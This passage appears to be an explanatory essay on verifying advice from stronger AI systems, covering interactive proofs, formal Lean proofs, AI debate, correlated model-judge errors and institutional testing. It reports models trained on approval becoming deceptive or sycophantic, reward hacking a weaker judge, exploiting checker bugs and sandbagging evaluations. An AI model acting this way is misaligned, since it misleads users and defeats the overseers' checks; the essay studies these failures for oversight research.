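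The faulty experiment is still informative about cases where a judge cannot check an answer and approval depends on how the answer sounds. The automated judge was in that position on every question it scored, and raters increasingly will be too as models tackle harder problems. But a more capable model may know the right answer, whereas the model in the experiment had seen only the beginning of the story.

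Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models that did have the relevant information. The models advised shoppers who wanted a product with some particular feature, and training rewarded them for immediate customer satisfaction. This is how often one small model, Llama-3-8b, told shoppers that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the model knew | Before training | After training |
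|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 88% | 98% |
| It did not know | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacked the feature | 12% | 68% |

Before training, the model was about seven times as likely to say that the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so its recommendation provided almost no evidence that the product had the feature. Separate questioning suggested that the model could still tell which products had the feature but had become less likely to say so. Training on ratings from customers who had used the product for a month might have made the model more honest.

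Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more deceptive even though they had instructions to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, while candidates gained 4.9% more votes with 22% more disinformation. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with human participants. They trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

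The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Sycophancy can come from raters who prefer agreement (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026), but training can also reduce it if the comparisons favour less sycophantic answers (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Developers can also reward correct answers directly where they have a way to check them. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

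### Judging the arguer instead of the argument

A listener who can't follow an argument may still be able to judge which of two people is arguing better. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. The listener infers from a speaker's performance that she knows more than her opponent and is therefore more likely to be right. His justification would be direct if he accepted her conclusion because he could see that her premises were true and supported it.

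Suppose two economists disagree about a tax. Whenever the first offers evidence, the second has a reply, but the first never answers the second's evidence. A listener may not know whether the replies are sound, but superior knowledge would explain why only the second economist always has a reply. Goldman gives less weight to speed and polish than to this pattern, because debaters and witnesses can get speed and polish from coaching. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy when people can earn a lot by having a good one.

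Judging a claim by who wins the debate works only if being right makes it easier to win. When two economists of similar ability debate a tax, it often does, because the one with the better case has more good replies available. If the one who is right wins 70% of the time, winning multiplies the odds that an economist is right by 70/30, or about 2.3. Suppose an AI system replaces one of them and wins 98% of the time when it is right and 94% of the time when it is wrong. Its winning multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.04, so a listener who correctly identifies the better arguer still learns almost nothing about the tax.

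An AI system can always produce another reply, so having an answer to everything is weak evidence that it knows more about the question. The quality of its replies may not be good evidence either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, but in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher for quality.

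Goldman's method therefore works less well as the gap between the arguers grows. A patient who used it to choose between her doctor and a very capable chatbot would side with the chatbot nearly every time, including when it was wrong. The method is more useful for comparing two equally strong AI systems that take opposite sides, which is the idea behind structured debate.

### Refusing to be moved

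The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recommends a more drastic policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, then by the rebuttals, then by the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He concluded that a skilled enough writer could persuade him of anything about ancient history, so he should stop letting such arguments change his mind and stay with the experts' view. The title borrows psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure, and Alexander thinks giving up on judging such arguments is often sensible.

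The more persuasive an adviser is, the weaker the evidence you get from being persuaded, unless you have other grounds to think that it argues only for what is true. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a clumsy arguer can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. When he convinces you, the odds that he is right go up sixfold. If a brilliant arguer can do it for 99% of true claims and 97% of false ones, being convinced should barely change the odds.

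A listener who ignores arguments also ignores the good ones. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude raised people's scores by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered them by 15 when it was deceptive. Ignoring it would therefore have been the better policy only if it was truthful less than about 55% of the time. With an adviser that argued for the right answer 95% of the time, someone who ignored it would have missed out on nearly 11 points.

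The policy also preserves the mistakes a person starts with. If everyone had followed it, GPT-4 Turbo could not have talked anyone out of a conspiracy theory. Alexander can reply that the conspiracy theorists should have believed the experts in the first place, but many of them had rejected the experts because of someone else's argument. People are also unlikely to apply the policy evenly. They already examine unwelcome claims more critically than welcome ones, and "I can't assess that argument" is a convenient reply to anything they would rather not hear.

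A milder version is to let an argument change one's opinion but wait before acting on it. Some participants in the conspiracy experiments seem to have done something like this. In the last of the four, Claude and Grok made people much more inclined to believe a theory but only slightly more willing to post in its favour on social media. The increase in willingness to post may have been due to chance. Arguments against a theory had a large effect on both belief and willingness to post. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

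Waiting gives a listener time to learn what the adviser left out, or to ask someone with no stake in the answer. It suits a decision about a pension better than one about a suspected stroke, because a stroke patient who waits until he can assess the argument may lose the benefit of treatment.

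## Proofs and debates that a weaker party can check

A listener who waits before acting on an argument can use the time to check it, and checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. Anyone with a laptop can multiply those factors to confirm the answer in a fraction of a second. The check works even if the person who supplied the factors is dishonest, because wrong factors won't give the right product.

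Most claims have no quick test. If an adviser tells you that a position in a board game is lost whatever you play, she may have no short proof, and checking every line of play could take centuries. Computer scientists have found that you can sometimes check a claim like this by asking the adviser questions that she could not reliably answer if it were false.

### Catching a bluffer with coin tosses

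A checking method is sound if even the most capable adviser has only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted. It is complete if an honest adviser can nearly always get a true claim accepted. A listener's ordinary filters tend to let through more false claims as the adviser gets cleverer, but a sound method keeps the probability of accepting one small however clever the adviser is.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and an adviser says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the balls differ in colour but can only guess if they are the same, so a bluffer would answer correctly in all k rounds with probability (1/2)^k. The last column assumes that he initially gave her claim a 1% chance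 of being true.

| Rounds, all answered correctly | Chance that a bluffer gets this far | His belief that she can tell the balls apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.99% |

This is a simple interactive proof, an exchange in which a weak checker uses random questions to test a more capable adviser's claim. It gives much stronger evidence than a track record. Twenty rounds of this test settle the claim about the balls. If she had instead answered 300 questions on other subjects correctly, he could conclude that her error rate was probably below 1%, but she might still be lying about the balls.

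The man has to keep his coin tosses secret, because an adviser who saw them in a mirror behind him could pass even if the balls were identical. Even when the tosses are secret, passing shows only that she can tell the balls apart, not that they are red and green, because she could have noticed a scratch on one of them.

### How much a weak checker can verify

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an adviser with unlimited computing power can prove a "yes" to a checker who has limited time and can toss coins. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory could answer, given enough time. "Limited" here means that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem is that the two classes are the same. One question in them is whether the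 first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. An unbeatable player could therefore prove to a novice that a position is won without taking the novice through every line of play.

Carsten Lund and colleagues found the main technique, and Adi Shamir used it to complete the proof in 1990. Suppose an adviser claims a total for a formula's values over every setting of 100 switches, each set to 0 or 1. There are about 10^30 settings, far too many to add up. The checker asks her for a polynomial that shows how the total over the other 99 switches depends on the first one. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the total she claimed, so if that total is false, her polynomial must be false too.

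The checker then picks a random number, puts it in place of the first switch, and asks her to prove the polynomial's value there in the same way. If the polynomials have degree 3, a false one can agree with the true one at no more than three points. When the checker picks from a billion numbers, a false claim therefore has at most a three in a billion chance of becoming a true one in each round. After 100 rounds, every switch has a number and the checker can work out the formula's value without her help. The checker accepts a false total less than once in three million attempts.

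The theorem shows that a checker can check claims from an adviser who is smarter by any margin. But it assumes that the question can be stated exactly, that the adviser cannot predict the random numbers, and that the checker calculates without mistakes. Someone who is tired or wants to believe the adviser may make mistakes, so it makes sense to have a computer program do the checking. The adviser may also need more computing power than any real system has, so a true claim could go unproved.

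### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians already use programs to check the work of an AI system that is ahead of them, relying on formal proofs rather than random questions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, nearly always by computer. Formal proofs used to be very slow to produce. The one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

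On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it. According to the hypothesis, the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is 1/2. The formal version of the hypothesis, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is only two lines long.

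The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. The fastest of Sutherland's checks took just over three minutes.

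Rubinstein (2026) describes further checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that they and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

Mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they understood why, because nobody had to follow the argument first. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright.

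### Trusting the checker

People can accept this proof without trusting Claude, but they do have to trust the programs that checked it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check on every proof, was missing a check. An independent checker called nanoda had an unrelated bug, and a week-old version of it also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

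In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared relying on a second checker to towing a spare car that won't run when the first breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. His complaint was fair at the time, but soon afterwards an AI specialised in cybersecurity found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

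Still, a second checker adds less protection than multiplying the error rates suggests. If two checkers each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a false proof, only one false proof in 10,000 would pass both. That figure assumes false proofs are random, but the Collatz proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the very place that Lean's kernel never inspected. A capable adviser can search for the rare false proof that passes every checker, so soundness requires that no such proof exists.

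Lean's developers have therefore added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision and proved that it is consistent, which means it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs the checker. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from such bugs.

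Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This is less worrying because Lean's original kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Trusting the statement

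A valid proof can also prove something other than what people wanted to know. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right, but it lets the numbers be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

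Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so the mistake would come to light. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code contained the main theorem, but a reader who heard that the paper came with Lean code might well have assumed it did.

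Checking the statement is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts have already vetted the definitions it uses. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that an AI system recently formalised. Just stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

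When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof may not show that the written one is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the formal proof, as long as it states the theorem correctly. But someone who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse a step from it, needs a separate check.

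### Settling a question by debate

Most advice has no formal statement. For such questions, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides while a weaker judge decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a 300-page lease allows the landlord to end it early. If one AI says no, the tenant must trust it or read the whole lease. Now suppose a second AI wins if it proves the first one wrong. If it finds a clause on page 212 that lets the landlord end the lease early, the tenant has to read only that page. If it finds nothing, that is evidence that the first AI was right, as long as the second was capable and trying to win.

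Debate can also narrow a dispute over a long calculation. Suppose one debater announces the result of a million steps. She gives her intermediate results at ten points, and her opponent says which stretch contains an error. They divide that stretch into ten and repeat. After six rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate, even for complex tasks. But work of this kind, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), makes the strong assumption that human judgement is an "oracle", a function that returns a yes or no to any question put to it. The aim is to consult it rarely. People tend to get some questions wrong, though, and a dishonest debater who knows which ones can try to steer the dispute towards them.

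### Debates with real judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. The judges did even better when the debaters' arguments were optimised for persuasiveness. Other researchers found that debate often did little good when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, which suggests that debate had helped in the earlier experiments mainly by giving judges evidence from the hidden text.

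In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an AI debate about them and chose again. Others heard from a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others. The debaters and the consultant were Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested AI judges.

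| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting, weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4b, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's answers, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic, and they did worse than guessing before the debate. If the debate had only confused them into guessing at random, their score would still have risen to about 50%. Their score after the debate corresponds to 53 correct answers out of 92, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in eleven. More encouragingly, 74% of people who were at least 75% confident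 after a debate had the right answer, compared with 61% of everyone in the same pool.

These rates fall far short of soundness. The man with the two balls can make his risk of being fooled as small as he likes by playing more rounds, because each coin toss is independent. Repeating a debate doesn't reduce the risk in the same way, because an argument that misleads one judge will probably mislead a similar judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that when one debater used an argument built around a common bias, human judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, although the samples were small.

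Whether criticism helps a judge seems to depend heavily on what the judge does with it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged the answer. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, without making it noticeably more likely to reject a right one. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and adding it led the judge to check less and to summarise the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it.

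This suggests that a user who asks a second AI to criticise the first should look for something he can check, such as a case in which the proposed program fails. If he just believes the critic, he has only changed which AI he defers to. A long argument between the two AIs may add little, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

Developers could also use debate during training to address the risk that a model learns to win approval for wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic challenged the answers. Peak accuracy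 was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words worked for these problems, but it could stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

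### Obfuscated arguments

A word limit won't help an honest critic who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. It has many steps, at least one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Her opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her hundred statements is false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, which may be too hard for both of them. If exactly one statement is false and he picks at random, he has a 99% chance of challenging a true one.

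In this case the judge could run the quick test too. For a long argument about economics or medicine, there may be no such test, and the judge sees only a critic insisting that something is wrong without being able to say what. A judge who sided with the critic would have to reject many sound arguments, since a dishonest critic can say the same about any of them. But if the judge sided with the first debater, she could win with false conclusions by hiding the mistake well enough.

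One response is to design debates in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater works through a calculation step by step, and the other can challenge any step. The judge then consults human judgement about that step alone. This works well if an honest debater can carry out every step, but an obfuscated argument depends on steps that neither side can work out.

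*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which the critic can challenge an argument without finding the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. If there are a hundred ranges and he doesn't know which contains a factor, he can give each statement a probability of 99%. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all hundred are true is only about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To defeat him, she would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

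The method has proofs of soundness and completeness, but it reliably accepts only stable arguments, meaning roughly those where small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential can fail this test even if it is valid. If the estimates for a hundred steps fall from 99.9% to 99%, the chance that all of them are true drops from 90% to 37%. The protocol rejects unstable arguments to avoid accepting false claims, so it also rejects some true ones. It is hard to say how often this would happen with the arguments people actually use.

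### Which advice these methods can reach

Formal proof works for claims that people can state exactly, such as a theorem or the claim that a timetable has no clashes. Engineers can also prove that a program meets its specification. For example, they could prove that a pacemaker never sends two pulses within a certain interval, but not that the interval is right for a particular patient.

Debate could cover more questions than formal proof, because a judge can read a clause or follow one step of a calculation without a formal statement of the whole question. But the experiments in which debate worked best used code, logic and mathematics, where researchers could score the judge against known answers. Elasky and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether their results carry over to areas without automatic checks. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and value judgements among the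 tasks for which no correct answers are available for training, and people would need debate most for these tasks.

Patients can partly check medical advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient he can do without an operation and cites a trial. He can confirm that the trial exists, and a second AI might point out that it excluded people his age. But whether he will do better without the operation depends on facts about his body that no one can specify completely, and he will never see what would have happened otherwise.

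Strategic advice is harder to check because it depends on how other people will react. If a company follows an AI's plan and loses money, its rivals may have done something nobody could have foreseen, or the plan may have been bad from the start. Political advice usually combines forecasts of people's reactions with views about what matters. On purely moral questions, debaters can expose a contradiction or a consequence that the judge overlooked. But a sound method is one that rarely leads the judge to accept false claims, so people who disagree about what would make a moral claim false cannot agree on whether a method is sound.

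A listener can still take less on trust by checking the parts of the advice that he can. Suppose a recommendation depends on ten claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. The chance that all ten are true is 35%. If he verifies eight of them, it rises to 81%. But an adviser who wants to mislead him will put any false claims among the other two.

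## Checking by groups, institutions and other AI systems

The listener may not have to take the other two claims on trust if somebody else can check them. Few patients could test a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, but other surgeons already have. Much of what protects people from bad expert advice works this way, with experts checking one another and everyone else relying on the result.

### How institutions check experts

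Certification checks the adviser. Sperber and colleagues point out that doctors, judges and accountants earn their credentials by satisfying people who are more qualified. Courts and scientific journals mostly check the claims themselves, through cross-examination and peer review. In practice, each kind of check affects the other. Lawyers attack a witness's reputation to weaken her testimony, and reviewers who should judge only the paper are often swayed by its author's name.

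Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Certification is therefore good at catching incompetence, but not mistakes that the whole profession makes. American courts also rely on agreement among experts. From 1923, they admitted scientific testimony only if its method had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced that test with a list of factors that includes general acceptance and peer review.

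Professional liability also depends on other experts. Under a rule an English court set out in 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. A judge who knows no medicine can apply this rule by listening to other doctors, so the threat of a lawsuit protects patients only from mistakes that other doctors can recognise.

All these institutions need people who are about as able as the expert and willing to say she is wrong. If an AI system outperforms every human specialist, no human examiner is more qualified than the system.

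### Reputations that feed on themselves

Institutions matter because ordinary vigilance works poorly on a large scale. Villagers who call John a liar have usually dealt with him, but most people who repeat a famous person's reputation have never dealt with that person. Sperber and colleagues warn that many reputations spread only because they are already widespread. They call the vigilance behind such beliefs "short-sighted", since people notice that two witnesses copied each other when both are in the room but not when the witnesses are strangers.

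Confidence in a report should fall as more people retell it. If each person passes it on correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of being intact after ten retellings. But reputations often grow as people repeat them, until people defer more to a celebrated authority than to anyone whose reliability they have tested themselves.

AI systems could speed this up. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent picking up a fictional story about a company's collapse while writing a report on market sentiment. Other systems read the report and repeat the story, which soon seems to have many sources. Agents could also deliberately create a false consensus by generating content that appears to come from several independent sources. A chatbot's reputation can grow in a similar way if each new user chooses it because many others have.

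### When agreement is evidence

Suppose one engineer tells you that a bridge is safe, and a second agrees. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what the second opinion adds. The rule multiplies the odds that the bridge is safe by the chance that the second engineer would agree with the first if she were right, divided by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong.

If he believes whatever she says, he will agree whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he agrees with her 80% of the time regardless of whether she is right. But if he would agree with 95% of her correct judgements and only 50% of her mistaken ones, his agreement nearly doubles the odds that she is right. So he only needs to be partly independent of her. He could inspect the bridge himself, or go through her calculations and be ready to reject them.

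Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, contrast a pupil who copies a classmate's answer with two specialists who read the same new book and both accept it. The pupil adds no support for the answer, but each specialist adds some for the book because each could have rejected it. *Belief dependence* (2019) proposes asking whether you should have expected the agreement. If you could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion counts as only one. By this standard, a person who consults two apps built on the same model gets little more than one opinion.

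Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle is true in general. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Followers can provide evidence if they chose their leader well. If a thousand engineers each looked for someone reliable on bridges and settled on the same woman, that is a good reason to trust her in general. But a novice who has already counted that reason shouldn't count it again when the thousand repeat her verdict on a particular bridge. The engineers may also have chosen her because the others did. To show what is right in Goldman's principle, Coady uses economists' work on information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who chose before them and so stop adding information.

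### How many opinions five AI systems are worth

The correlation between two advisers' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If n advisers have errors of equal variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent advisers, it would be v/m. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the group's average is as variable as the average of that many independent advisers.

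For five AI systems whose errors correlate at 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 3 systems | 5 systems | 10 systems | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Several groups have measured this correlation for language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge set-ups that checked product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better.

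| Panel | Correlation of errors | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel is the most relevant to someone who asks several leading chatbots the same question. Each of its three models was right about 92% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, two such models are both wrong on nearly 5% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If the second model is used to check the first, it agrees with 96% of the first model's right answers but also with about 60% of its wrong ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.6, whereas an independent model of the same accuracy would multiply them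 by 11.5.

Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection because they can still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

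Strong models' errors may be correlated only because these models fail mainly on questions that are very hard or have a faulty answer key. Difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the weaker models found each item, the correlation among the frontier models barely changed on their main dataset. Faulty keys are harder to rule out. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so if the models all read a sentence differently from most people, that counts as a shared error even if their reading is defensible. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models missed the same six of 46 difficult science questions, but lists flaws in the questions among the possible causes.

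*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, among three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. This figure deserves less weight because measuring errors against the same outcomes automatically produces some correlation. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone if it includes weaker models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were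 wrong on one item in eleven.

Voting can still help, and the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models helps to the extent that their errors differ, but cannot remove the cases in which they all agree on one wrong answer. Accuracy matters as well as independence, because weaker models make different mistakes from stronger ones but also make more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, yet on their main dataset the three models from different companies were more accurate by themselves (93.3% against 91.5%).

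Shared errors could weaken human institutions too, if they all rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected everywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged would have gained little by applying elsewhere. A patient seeking a second opinion from another hospital could have the same problem if both hospitals used similar models.

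### Who checks AI systems now

No board examines general-purpose chatbots before they give medical or legal advice, though doctors and lawyers must pass such exams before they practice. Several other organizations test AI systems, but mostly for things other than their competence to give this advice.

Benchmark companies such as Artificial Analysis can show which model knows more or guesses less, but only on questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It also reviews developers' claims about risk. When it reviewed Anthropic's, it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

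The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether leading models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and tries to get past their safeguards. In 2024 it said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it would not declare any system safe. The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, but the Act's rules for these models focus more on documentation, copyright and large-scale risks than on whether a chatbot gives sound advice about, for example, pensions.

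Testers can be most confident in a result when a model's success directly demonstrates an ability. If a model breaks into a test network, they don't have to rely on its claim that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed a better prompt or may have held back. Passing an honesty test doesn't prove that a model is honest, because a strategically dishonest model would pass too.

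Marking answers also becomes harder as models overtake the people who write the questions. One solution is to let an AI mark them, but Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. For example, a judge that compares each answer with its own and is right 90% of the time will give a perfect model a score of 90% and an exact copy of itself 100%.

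Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose subjecting AI systems to more of the institutional checks that human experts face. Systems would have to meet an agreed standard in each field, in tests supervised by experts, before people relied on them widely. Once systems know more than the experts, testers would judge whether the systems' reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent, instead of marking their answers. But persuasive systems are best at producing plausible reasoning, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning is often a rationalisation added afterwards.

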